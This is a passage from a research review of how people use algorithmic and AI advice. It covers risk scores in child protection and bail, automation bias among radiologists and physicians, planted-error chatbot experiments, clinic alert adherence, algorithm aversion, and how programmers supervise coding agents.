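The most encouraging evidence comes from Colorado, where Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, randomised whether teams of social workers could see the risk score. The trial ran from November 2020 to March 2022 and covered 4,681 children. Each team read the allegation aloud, looked up the score if it was available, and discussed the case until everyone agreed. The researchers kept each family in the same group if someone reported it again, so that teams would not later see scores for families in the comparison group.

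Children whose teams could see the score went on to have 21% fewer hospital visits for injuries than children whose teams could not, a result of borderline significance (p = 0.068). Their average on an index combining six kinds of visit that can indicate abuse or neglect was 0.05 standard deviations lower (p = 0.046), and the share of them in the worst 1% on that index was 60% lower. The researchers had chosen the six kinds of visit in advance, but not how to combine them or the focus on the worst 1%. They found no significant difference in new reports or in removals to foster care, though the trial was too small to detect even large effects on removals.

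Child-protection workers seem to have chosen better which children to investigate when they saw the risk score, but not by following it. They investigated about 30% of reports with or without the score, and seeing it did not make them more likely to investigate children with high scores. Children they decided not to investigate had fewer worrying hospital visits later if the team had seen the score. Among children they did investigate, investigators discovered an injury in about 11% when the team had seen the score, compared with 6% when it had not.

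Grimon and Mills think that the score summarised the family's history and freed workers to think about what had changed. The teams' notes offer some support for this, because teams with the score more often mentioned custody, siblings and whether a problem was new. The benefits were concentrated in complicated cases, such as those where the notes showed uncertainty. This differs from how people use advice in most experiments, because a worker can benefit from the score without moving their own judgement towards it.

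A high score also does not mean another visit will help. In the year before the report, agencies had already investigated 30% of the children with the highest score. A visit might prevent more harm in a family with a lower score and a sudden new problem.

The researchers conclude that workers and the algorithm together do better than either alone. The trial supports this for workers alone, but the comparison with the algorithm alone depends on a calculation. The calculation assumes that the algorithm would investigate the 30% of children with the highest scores, and that children whom only the workers would investigate would do no worse without a visit. The second assumption favours the algorithm. For realistic benefits of a visit, workers with the score still did better, but the difference was within the margin of error.

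The evidence against forcing workers to investigate every child with the top score is stronger. When workers did not have the score, the top-scoring children they did not investigate later had worrying hospital visits far more often than average. When workers had the score, the rate among such children was close to average (p = 0.070 for the difference), so a compulsory rule would have had less harm left to prevent.

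### Racial disparities

Discretion has no consistent effect on racial disparities in these studies. Albright found that lenient recommendations widened the gap between Black and white defendants with identical risk scores, because judges varied in how closely they followed the recommendations. Among defendants equally likely to misbehave, about a third of judges in the mid-Atlantic city had smaller racial gaps in release than the algorithm. After a shocking case, judges became 10 percentage points less likely to release non-white defendants, but their likelihood of releasing white defendants barely changed.

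In Dane County, showing the judge the score did not significantly change the judge's errors for white or non-white arrestees. Following the score alone would have led to unnecessary cash bail more often than the judge's decisions did, especially for non-white arrestees.

The Colorado results suggest that disparities were smaller when workers had the score, but the samples were small. Without the score, workers investigated low-scoring Black children at a rate 60 percentage points higher than other low-scoring children, while the rates were similar when workers had it. Only 170 children in the trial were Black, and some groups in this comparison may have had as few as 23 children. The gaps in hospital visits by race, ethnicity, sex and income also narrowed, but not by a statistically significant amount. An earlier version of the paper reported a highly significant result, which the researchers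 later traced to a software problem.

Grimon and Mills calculated that the algorithm alone would have selected more Hispanic and low-income children for investigation than the workers did. An algorithm can therefore reduce one disparity when people use it as advice but increase another if it replaces their judgement.

### What counts as a wrong override?

All of these comparisons require a definition of a right decision. Angelova and colleagues have an unusually clear one, because the law in the city they study allows bail judges to consider only the risk of missed court dates and new arrests. By that standard, releasing a riskier defendant out of sympathy is a mistake. The researchers acknowledge that a judge with other aims might do badly on their measure without being bad at predicting misconduct.

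Sentencing is different because the law lets judges pursue several aims at once. For example, young offenders may be more likely to reoffend, which raises their scores, but a judge may also consider them less to blame and give them a shorter sentence. A study that counts only new crimes will treat that leniency as an error. Stevenson and Doleac interpret judges' systematic departures from the score as a sign that they have other aims like this, and Angelova and colleagues warn that their own method is hard to apply to sentencing.

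The law can require child-protection workers to go against a risk score. In Colorado, they must investigate a clear allegation of sexual abuse even if the family has no history and a low score. They should not investigate a family with a long history if the new allegation does not meet the legal definition of abuse or neglect.

The predicted outcome may also be a poor guide to what a decision can achieve. Imai and colleagues divide arrestees into "safe" people, who would behave well whatever the judge decides, "risky" people, who would misbehave whatever the judge decides, and "preventable" cases, who would misbehave only if released. A strict decision prevents misconduct only in the last group, but a score that predicts misconduct after release is high for both the risky and the preventable. Foster care has a further problem as a measure of danger, because whether a child is removed from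 home depends on the agency's past decisions as well as on what happened to the child.

People can also agree on the aim but disagree about how bad each error is. Ben-Michael and colleagues calculate that the Dane County judge is preferable to the score alone for anyone who considers unnecessary cash bail at least 1.63 times as bad as a missed court date. For new violent crime the threshold is 0.35, so the judge is preferable even for someone who considers such a crime almost three times as bad as unnecessary bail. For someone who considers it ten times as bad, the data are inconclusive.

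Researchers can often check whether overrides serve an aim such as mercy or fairness, so citing that aim is not enough to justify an override. Angelova and colleagues tested whether the less accurate judges were giving up accuracy for racial fairness, and found that the more accurate judges also tended to be fairer. The researchers also weighted offences by their cost to society, in case judges cared more about serious crimes, and 91% of judges still did worse than the algorithm. An agency could make such checks easier by stating which aims may justify an override and asking staff to record their aim each time.

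## How often do people follow the machine when it is wrong?

The faulty scores in Allegheny County were an accident, but researchers can create the same situation on purpose. They give participants advice that is right in some cases and wrong in others, then count how often participants accept the wrong advice. Because the researchers already know which advice is wrong, they don't have to wait for outcomes or worry about selective labels.

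Counting how often people follow wrong advice can overstate the machine's influence, as can measuring adherence in general, because some people would have given the same answer without advice. To find out how many, researchers need a group that works on the same cases without advice, and some of the best-known experiments lack one.

Acceptance rates from experiments also don't carry over to ordinary work. Researchers often make 30% to 50% of the advice wrong because they need enough errors to analyse, while a system in daily use may be wrong in only a few cases in a hundred. The errors may be easier or harder to spot than those a real system makes. In medical studies, the mix of cases also matters. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* warns that a set of scans with more cancers than usual may shift a radiologist's threshold without the radiologist noticing.

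Some newer experiments come closer to everyday use. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) describes a laboratory study in which researchers inserted plausible misinformation into a chatbot's answers in three realistic tasks. Participants had a search engine next to the chat window, and the researchers measured how much of the misinformation ended up in their finished work.

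### Radiologists with a simulated AI

An experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023) is the reference point from before the spread of chatbots. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, treats it as the clearest estimate of automation bias. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The researchers chose a suggested rating for each mammogram and presented it as the output of a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all right, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

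| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

If these rates apply to the 40 later mammograms, inexperienced radiologists rated about 62% of them correctly and very experienced ones about 71%. A radiologist who copied every suggestion would have rated 70% correctly. The inexperienced radiologists did worse than the fake AI because they rejected a fifth of its correct suggestions.

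The mammogram experiment compares right and wrong suggestions, so it doesn't show how well the same radiologists would have done alone. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports an experiment in which nine readers looked at 20 brain scans with and without an AI's markings. On some scans, the AI marked harmless features that resemble an aneurysm (a bulge in a blood vessel). Without the AI, inexperienced readers rated these scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings, but with the false markings they did so in only 7. The number fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers.

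Experience seems to protect radiologists from wrong machine advice more than it protected the French recruiters, perhaps because radiologists learn over the years what harmless variation looks like. But the aneurysm study had too few readers at each level of experience to show that very experienced readers are never misled, and in the mammogram experiment such readers clearly were misled.

### Physicians with a chatbot

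Chatbots built on large language models give physicians a diagnosis with reasons, rather than a rating or a mark on an image. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o as well as conventional sources. For half of the physicians, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three cases. About 70% of participants consulted the chatbot, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

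| | Error-free recommendations | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score for diagnostic reasoning | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points |
| Leading diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points |

These scores appear to cover all six cases. If so, the loss on the three cases with planted errors would be about twice the overall loss, or between 29 and 37 points on the leading diagnosis.

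All the participants had taken the AI course, so the trial shows that wrong advice can still mislead trained physicians, but not whether the training helped. Physicians whose chatbot was wrong in half of the cases did worse than those whose chatbot made no errors. But the trial had no group without a chatbot, so the physicians who received wrong advice may still have done as well as they would have alone.

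Physicians can also fail to benefit from a chatbot that is right. In an earlier trial, access to a chatbot did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although the chatbot scored higher by itself (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*).

### "Cognitive surrender"

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports the largest set of experiments that plant errors in a chatbot's answers. Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny, which they distinguish from deliberately delegating a task, as when someone uses a calculator.

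Across three experiments and a small online replication, 1,372 people each tried to solve seven puzzles that each had an obvious but wrong answer. In the most famous example of such a puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people answer 10. Participants could consult GPT-4o in a chat window next to each puzzle. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to about half of the puzzles and the obvious wrong answer to the rest, with a short explanation each time.

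In the first experiment, participants consulted the chatbot on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they adopted 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. People without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles, while those with access to it solved 71.0% when it was right and 31.5% when it was wrong.

Wrong advice did less harm than the 80% acceptance rate suggests, because the chatbot's wrong answers were the ones that people tend to think of by themselves. Many participants who adopted them would have been wrong anyway. Wrong advice lowered accuracy by 14.3 percentage points, and participants consulted the chatbot on 52.8% of the puzzles for which it gave wrong advice. Assuming that the chatbot made no difference when it wasn't consulted, participants lost about 27 right answers for every 100 times they consulted it and received a wrong one. That is a large effect, but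 only a third of the 80 they would have lost if everyone who accepted a wrong answer would otherwise have been right.

Participants did slightly better on average with this chatbot than without one, although it was wrong half the time. The table shows the share of puzzles they solved. For the first experiment, the last column averages the results with right and wrong answers.

| Experiment | Without the chatbot | With the chatbot |
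|---|---|---|
| First | 46% | 51% |
| Second, no time limit | 47% | 52% |
| Second, 30 seconds per puzzle | 33% | 39% |
| Third, no bonus or feedback | 42% | 50% |
| Third, bonus and feedback | 64% | 63% |

Some of these gains could be due to chance. Still, people who solve fewer than half of the puzzles alone lose little by copying an adviser that is right half the time and otherwise makes a common mistake. Shaw and Nave accept that surrender can be sensible when the system is statistically better than the person.

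In the first experiment, the chatbot raised participants' confidence about twice as much as their accuracy. Participants with the chatbot were 77% confident in their answers on average, compared with 65% for those without it. The chatbot users' confidence did not fall significantly when more of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

Time pressure did not make people more likely to accept wrong answers. In the second experiment, participants adopted 72% of the wrong answers they consulted when they had a 30-second limit and 75% when they did not. They adopted fewer of the right answers with the limit (67%, compared with 80%), possibly because some ran out of time. Researchers have found that people give advice more weight under time pressure, but these results suggest that this does not necessarily lead to more over-reliance.

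In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery ticket for each right answer and learned after each puzzle whether they had been right. They rejected 42% of the wrong answers they consulted, compared with 20% for the other participants, and accepted slightly more of the right ones. The same participants received both the bonus and the feedback, so the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed. Together, the two also made people much better at solving puzzles without help, which probably accounts for part of the improvement in judging the answers they consulted.

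In the first experiment, people who trusted AI more were more likely to adopt its wrong answers, and people who scored higher on a short intelligence test were less likely to. The puzzles limit how far any of these figures apply elsewhere. They are designed to mislead, they have nothing to do with anyone's job, and a modern language model normally solves them unless someone instructs it not to.

### Consultants and entrepreneurs

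Researchers can also look for a realistic task that the model gets wrong without being told to. Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2023) did this in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, an experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. In one task, the consultants used a spreadsheet and interview notes to decide which of a company's brands had the best growth prospects. The spreadsheet looked complete, but details in the interviews changed the answer. GPT-4, then the leading model, tended to miss this.

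Without AI, 84.5% of consultants found the right answer. With GPT-4, 70% did, and with GPT-4 and a short training in how to use it, 60% did. So of the consultants who would have been right without AI, at least 17% were wrong when they used it, and at least 29% were wrong when they also had the training. Like the trial in Pakistan, this gives little reason to think that a general introduction to AI protects people from its errors. On other tasks that suited the model better, consultants with GPT-4 did better work than those without it.

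The result shows that skilled people can miss an error in their own field with the evidence against the machine's answer in front of them. But the researchers chose the task because the model would fail at it, so we can't infer from the result how often consultants go wrong in their normal work.

Most business advice can't be checked against a single correct answer. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment that gave a random selection of 640 small-business owners in Kenya access to an AI mentor built on GPT-4. On average, the mentor had no clear effect on their businesses. But owners who had been doing well before the experiment improved their results by roughly 15%, while those who had been doing badly did about 8% worse. The two groups appear to have received similar advice but acted on different parts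 of it. A price cut may help one shop and ruin another, so an owner can make a mistake by choosing badly from a list of reasonable suggestions. Experiments that plant errors in the advice would not detect this kind of mistake.

### Warnings in Kenyan clinics

People can ignore an AI system's warnings about their work as well as follow bad ones. Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, uses a tool based on GPT-4o that reads a patient's record during the visit. It shows green if it finds no problem, yellow for a moderate concern and red for a serious one. Clinicians must acknowledge a red alert before continuing, but they don't have to change anything.

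In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues compared 39,849 visits to clinicians whom Penda had randomly assigned to work with or without the tool. OpenAI funded the study and employed several of the researchers. Independent physicians rated a sample of the records without knowing which clinicians had the tool. They found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with the tool.

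At first, clinicians largely ignored the warnings. Between 35% and 40% of visits ended with an unresolved red alert, about the same as in the comparison group, where the tool ran but clinicians couldn't see its alerts. Penda then made the tool faster, coached clinicians and showed them how they ranked against their colleagues. The share of visits with an unresolved alert fell to 20%, while it stayed at 40% in the comparison group.

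Some clinicians left alerts unresolved because they wrote up their notes after the patient had gone to collect medicine, when the warning came too late, and not because they distrusted the tool. Leaving an alert unresolved was also not always wrong. The physicians found a treatment error in 68% of visits that ended on red for treatment, and in 34% of those that ended on green. A clinician who takes a green mark as proof that the treatment is correct would therefore miss many errors, and studies that count only responses to warnings cannot detect this over-reliance.

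*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) then tested the tool in a randomised trial with 103 clinicians and 9,691 patients. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts.

| Panel's view of the alert | Share | Clinician's response | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definitely or mostly safe and appropriate | 91.8% | Followed it fully | 19.5% |
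| Neutral | 4.0% | Followed it partly | 57.3% |
| Unsafe or inappropriate to some degree | 4.2% | Did not follow it | 23.2% |

The panel considered the clinicians' response unjustified in 71.6% of cases. Very few of these responses can have come from following bad alerts, since only 42 of the 1,000 alerts contained unsafe or inappropriate advice. Most were cases of under-reliance, and in at least two thirds of them the clinicians had followed the advice at least in part, so a yes-or-no measure of adherence would have missed most of the problem. In *Over-Relying on Reliance*, Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025) argue more generally that measures such as trust and reliance often don't show when AI is useful to clinicians.

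It is less clear that patients would have benefited if clinicians had followed more alerts. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians, the estimate favoured the tool, but the difference was not statistically significant. The panel and the physicians in the earlier study judged written records, which the tool clearly improved, but better records may not lead to much better health when most patients recover anyway.

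### Fluent explanations

*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* describes how language models can present invented facts as confidently as true ones, which makes the errors hard to detect. It gives the example of lawyers who submitted a court brief with six citations to cases that did not exist. Looking up any of the six would have exposed the error, but nothing in the text suggested a need to check.

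Explanations tend to make people accept more advice, whether it is right or wrong. In an experiment summarised in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), explanations alone had this effect, but people relied less on wrong answers when the response cited sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) reports that, in other studies, people who received ChatGPT's explanations were less accurate when its answer was wrong, and people with AI access checked fewer facts when they answered medical questions.

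More persuasive advice can still improve decisions if it is usually right. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, the advice was right 75% of the time. One group saw only the overall recommendation, while another also saw the separate pieces of advice behind it and a written explanation.

| | Recommendation only | With detail and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted right advice | 67.8% | 77.4% |
| Accepted wrong advice | 56.2% | 64.6% |
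| Right decisions | 61.8% | 66.9% |

The explanations did not help people tell right advice from wrong. People accepted more of both, and their decisions improved only because right advice was three times as common as wrong advice. If more than 53% of the advice had been wrong, the same changes in acceptance would have made decisions worse. Even with explanations, people did worse than they would have by accepting every recommendation.

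These results do not show that chatbots cause more automation bias than older systems. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this a plausible concern that the studies it found had not tested directly. A direct test would give people the same wrong answers, with and without fluent text, from systems with equally good reputations.

### Missing an error or trusting for good reason

A person may accept wrong advice because they failed to notice a visible error, or because they had good reason to trust the source. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with clear examples of both. In the version with feedback, 123 students answered two-option questions about physics, probability and similar subjects, then discussed five of them with GPT-4.5, which the researchers had told to argue for a particular answer as persuasively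 as it could. In the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. The students learned the right answer after each of these conversations.

In the fifth conversation, the chatbot always argued against the student's own answer, on a question the student had been unsure about. It persuaded 95% of students in the group where it had always been right, 80% where it had been right half the time, and 61% where it had always been wrong. Across all three groups, the students' average confidence rose from 21% to 76%, but their accuracy went from 51% to 47%.

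In the group with the reliable chatbot, 96% of students for whom its final argument was false accepted it. This was understandable, because they were close to guessing and the chatbot had been right four times out of four. Students whose chatbot had always been wrong had no such reason to trust it, and with only two options, their best response was to choose the opposite of what it argued. Yet 61% of them switched, when about 40% might have done so by chance given how unsure they were. In their ratings afterwards, this group recognised that the chatbot had often been wrong.

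Across Jones and colleagues' four experiments, students with feedback followed a consistently right chatbot 67% of the time and a consistently wrong one 21% of the time. Students without feedback followed the wrong chatbot at least as often as the right one (48% against 38%). The chatbots were set up to persuade, so these figures probably overstate how convincing an unintentional error would be.

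People can also judge a case correctly and still follow wrong advice from a machine. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* describes a simulation in which trainee radiologists saw wrong risk estimates from a language model. In 19.4% of the cases where they had rated the breast image correctly, they changed their recommendation for the patient to fit the wrong estimate. Better training in reading images would not have prevented these mistakes, because the trainees had already read the images correctly.

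As machines improve, it becomes easier to justify following them even when you doubt them. Suppose a person checking yes-or-no advice doubts 60% of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones.

| Share of advice that is wrong | Suspicions that are justified | Accuracy if the person overrides whenever suspicious | Accuracy if the person always follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 86% | 75% | 50% |
| 30% | 72% | 81% | 70% |
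| 4% | 20% | 89% | 96% |
| 1% | 6% | 90% | 99% |

The person is equally good at noticing errors in every row. If accepting wrong advice is as bad as rejecting correct advice, and the person cannot check further, acting on every suspicion does more harm than good once less than about 14% of the advice is wrong. The best policy is then to accept everything, which raises the share of wrong advice they accept from 40% to 100%. A high acceptance rate for wrong advice is therefore poor evidence of carelessness when the system is accurate. If the person can check further, a suspicion may still be a good reason to do so, which is the idea behind designs that prompt people to take a second look.

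The errors that remain may also be harder to notice. The newer mammography software discussed earlier improved mainly on cancers that radiologists already find. If language models improve in the same way, they will first stop making the mistakes that an attentive user would catch. People would then accept a larger share of the remaining errors even if they checked as carefully as before.

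## Does experience teach people when to rely on the machine?

Someone who works with the same machine for months sees it succeed and fail many times, and could learn from this when to follow it. The results of two well-known sets of experiments on how people respond to algorithms seem to conflict. In one, people abandoned an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. In the other, they gave an algorithm's advice more weight than advice from other people.

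### Aversion and appreciation

In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked 361 people to use business students' application files to predict each student's percentile rank among their classmates. Some first practised on 15 students and learned how accurate their own forecasts, a statistical model's, or both had been. All participants then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their bonus for ten more students. The bonus was $1 for each forecast within five percentiles of the student's actual rank.

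The model was more accurate than the participants, with an average error of 22 percentiles against their 27. The first row of the table uses counts from *An example data analysis*, in which Collins reanalysed the original data. The last column shows the share of forecasts that actually came within five percentiles.

| | No practice | Saw own results | Saw model's results | Saw both | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
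| Chose the model | 65% | 63% | 26% | 23% | – |
| Expected success rate of the model | 47% | 48% | 28% | 37% | 18% |
| Expected success rate of own forecasts | 37% | 27% | 33% | 32% | 14% |

People who saw the model's results learned that it was much less accurate than people without practice expected. But they still overrated their own forecasts, which were less accurate than the model's. Those who saw both sets of results expected the model to succeed somewhat more often than they themselves would, yet 77% of them bet on their own forecasts. The researchers asked about these expectations after participants had made their choice, so some participants may have answered in ways that justified it.

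The effect was weaker in a second task, in which people ranked American states by their number of airline passengers. The model's errors in this task were about half as large as the participants'. The reported statistics imply that seeing both sets of results had an effect of 0.38 in the student task and 0.15 in an airline study with 1,036 people, on a scale from 0 (no effect) to 1 (the largest possible). Dietvorst and colleagues ran that large study as a replication because some similar earlier studies had given weaker results.

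Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, measured how much weight people gave to advice. Everyone in a task received the same advice, but some read that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people.

| Task | Participants | Weight on advice from people | Weight on advice from an algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess a person's weight from a photograph | 202 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
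| Predict songs' chart positions | 215 | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| Predict whom someone would find attractive | 286 | 0.26 | 0.38 |

The differences in the first and third tasks were a little over 0.4 standard deviations, a moderate effect. When another group could choose their adviser, 39 of 52 people chose the algorithm over another participant. Logg and colleagues also asked 119 researchers to predict the outcome of the attraction task, and on average the researchers wrongly expected people to give the algorithm less weight.

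The two sets of results conflict less than their names suggest. In the 2015 experiment, most people who had not seen the model's results chose its forecasts over their own, so both groups of researchers found that people's first impressions of algorithms were favourable. The participants who gave algorithms more weight had not seen them make mistakes. They were also deciding how far to trust an algorithm compared with other people, whereas most of Dietvorst and colleagues' participants had to give up their own forecasts to use the model's. When Logg and colleagues repeated the airline task with 403 people who had no practice, participants preferred the algorithm less strongly if the alternative was their own estimate.

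People can also prefer an algorithm's advice to another person's and still rely on it too little. When participants estimated the weight of a person in a photograph, the advice was 163 pounds and the true weight was 164. They should have moved their estimates almost all the way to the advice, but they moved them less than halfway, even when they thought the advice came from an algorithm.

Both results have exceptions. Logg and colleagues found that experienced national security professionals relied on algorithms less than ordinary participants did, which made them less accurate. They also cite experiments by Dijkstra in which people continued to favour a computer's arguments after seeing it err, and other experiments in which people preferred their friends' recommendations of books, films and jokes to an algorithm's. These results suggest that people have no general attitude to algorithms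 that predicts how they will treat a particular one.

### Why successes teach so little

When a machine is better than a person, it is often only slightly better, and a small advantage is hard to notice from a few cases. Dietvorst and colleagues cite an analysis of 136 studies in which algorithms outperformed people by 10% on average. If a machine is right 85% of the time and a person 80%, and their errors are unrelated, the person will do at least as well as the machine over 20 cases about 40% of the time. The machine's expected lead reaches twice the margin that chance alone typically produces only after roughly 460 cases with known outcomes. The recruiters in Dell'Acqua's study practised with their AI on only eight applications.

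Even after 15 practice forecasts in the student task, 29 of the 90 people who saw both sets of results had not seen the model do better. But chance cannot explain the whole effect. Across all five studies, 83% of the people who saw both sets of results did see the model do better, and they were still less likely to choose it than people who had not seen its results.

People also seem to hold errors against a machine more than against a person. Seeing the model's results lowered confidence in the model in all four studies that tested this, while seeing a person's results lowered confidence in the person in only one. One reason may be that people expect too much of machines. In the large airline study, participants without practice expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it ranked only 6 correctly. Someone who expects near perfection will be disappointed by every error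 and unsurprised by right answers.

People may also expect their own mistakes to be temporary. Dietvorst and colleagues found that participants thought people were better than the model at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. Someone who believes this can treat their own bad forecast as a lesson but the model's as a permanent fault. The belief is partly reasonable because a fixed model does not improve, but a person may improve too slowly to catch up with it.

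People can learn how good a machine is overall when feedback is quick and differences in quality are large. In a study by Jones and colleagues, students followed a chatbot that was always right far more often than one that was always wrong. Learning which individual recommendations to follow is harder. Even with feedback, people gave an algorithm much the same weight whether or not they had useful private information.

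### Learning only from the cases one acts on

Sometimes people find out whether the machine was right only if they act. In *Is Your Machine Better Than You?*, de Véricourt and Gurkan (2023) model a doctor who decides whether each patient needs a biopsy. The doctor has their own impression and a machine's recommendation, but does not know whether the machine is more accurate than they are. They can revise their trust in the machine only after a biopsy, because nothing else reveals whether the patient was ill.

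Suppose that 50 of 1,000 patients are ill and that the doctor alone correctly diagnoses 80% of the ill and 80% of the healthy. A better machine correctly diagnoses 90% of each group, and a worse one 70%. The doctor has the better machine and starts by following it.

The better machine recommends 140 biopsies, of which 45 find disease and 95 do not. Each biopsy that finds disease raises the doctor's trust a little, because that result is 1.3 times as likely with the better machine as with the worse one. False alarms are three times as likely with the worse machine, so each one lowers trust a lot, and the doctor ends up losing trust in the better machine. Its main advantage is that it spares 855 healthy patients a biopsy, compared with 665 for the worse machine, but the doctor learns nothing from those patients.

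When trust has fallen far enough, the doctor goes back to relying on their own impression. They biopsy some patients whom the machine classified as healthy, and discover that it was usually right about them. Trust recovers, the doctor follows the machine again, and the cycle repeats. With these accuracies, the doctor's trust never settles if fewer than about a third of patients are ill.

If more than about 65% of patients need treatment, the doctor may make the opposite mistake and come to believe permanently that the worse machine is better. Most of that machine's recommendations to treat are right because most patients need treatment, and the doctor never discovers the patients it wrongly ruled out. Whether this happens depends partly on luck in the early cases.

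De Véricourt and Gurkan also prove that a doctor who always acted on their own impression, and compared each result with the machine's recommendation, would eventually learn the truth. The problem of missing outcomes resembles that of selective labels in court records, except that here it misleads the person making the decisions as well as the researcher.

The doctor in the model overlooks how many biopsies each machine recommends. In the example, the better machine recommends 140 and the worse one 320, so counting the recommendations would soon distinguish them. Real doctors may notice this, and the model has not been tested on them. Still, it offers a second explanation for persistent overrides. ESMT Berlin's *Machines can make better decisions than humans* (2023) points out that people who keep overruling a good machine may have had too few chances to learn how good it is, and need not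 have distrusted machines from the start.

### How programmers supervise coding agents

Programmers often get faster feedback because faulty code may fail as soon as they run it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) tracked how people supervise Claude Code, an AI agent that writes and runs software. At the time, the agent asked for approval before each action unless users changed the settings.

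According to Blockchain News, new users of an AI agent let it run with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (the work it does in response to one message), compared with 5% for new users.

These figures suggest that people change how they supervise as they gain experience. Someone who approves every action can stop a mistake by refusing permission, so they have less need to interrupt than someone who lets the agent run and has to watch for problems. Experienced users interrupt more often, but they aren't necessarily more vigilant, since their interruptions may be replacing refusals that the figures don't count.

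The figures also don't show whether users interrupted at the right moments or missed serious errors. People who reach 750 sessions may have been different from the start, and they may give the agent harder tasks. Anthropic acknowledges that some of the rise in automatic approval may come from users adjusting the settings to their taste as they get to know the product.

Other data from the study suggest that habits change gradually. The longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. The increase stayed smooth even when new models appeared, which suggests that better models were not the only cause.

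Later figures will be hard to compare with these. Anthropic announced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that, from August 14, new sessions on several plans would run in auto mode, where a classifier screens the agent's actions. A rise in automatic approval after that date may reflect the new default more than anything users have learned.

### When a trial changes the people in it

To measure the effect of experience, researchers need to control how much of it people get. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with the possibility that people adapt to it. They define four effects, each a comparison of the outcomes of decisions at the same point in time.

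| Effect | Outcomes for people who | Minus outcomes for people who |
|---|---|---|
| Global | have had advice in every case | have never had it |
| Immediate | get advice for the first time | have never had it |
| Habituation | have had advice in every case | get it for the first time |
| Skilling | had advice in every case until now and have just lost it | have never had it |

The global effect is the sum of the immediate effect and habituation. Separating them can change what an organisation should do. If advice harms decisions at first but helps after practice, staff may need training before they use it on real cases. Staff may have begun to follow the advice too readily or to ignore it if an early benefit fades.

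Many trials randomly switch advice on and off from case to case for the same person. This can give the wrong answer, because earlier cases with advice may affect how the person handles later ones. One model in Wang and Baiocchi describes someone who follows advice more readily the more they have used it, whether or not the advice is right.

Suppose the machine is right in 80% of yes-or-no cases. A person's answers match the machine's 60% of the time before they have ever seen its advice, 70% when they first see it, and 90% after long use.

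| Person's experience of the advice | Agrees with the machine | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Never had it | 60% | 56% |
| Sees it for the first time | 70% | 62% |
| Has had it in every case for a long time | 90% | 74% |
| Has had it in a random half of cases for a long time, and has it now | 80% | 68% |

An organisation that gave people the advice in every case would eventually gain 18 percentage points in accuracy. The trial would show a gain of only 12 points, because its participants develop only half as strong a habit of deferring to the machine. Growing deference improves decisions in this example because the machine is more accurate than the person.

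A trial that shows people only half of the advice can also exaggerate its lasting benefit. This happens if people pay less attention to advice each time they see it fail, because they see fewer of its failures during the trial. In the model, the exaggeration is greatest for a machine that is right 75% of the time. People see a more accurate machine fail less often, so they have less reason to stop listening, and they lose less by ignoring a less accurate one. The trial can also make advice look better than it is if using advice makes people worse at working alone, because their results with advice are then compared with weakened results without it.

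The Dane County bail trial switched the score on and off in this way. Imai and colleagues tested whether earlier cases had affected later ones and found no evidence that they had, but acknowledged that their test might have been too weak to detect an effect.

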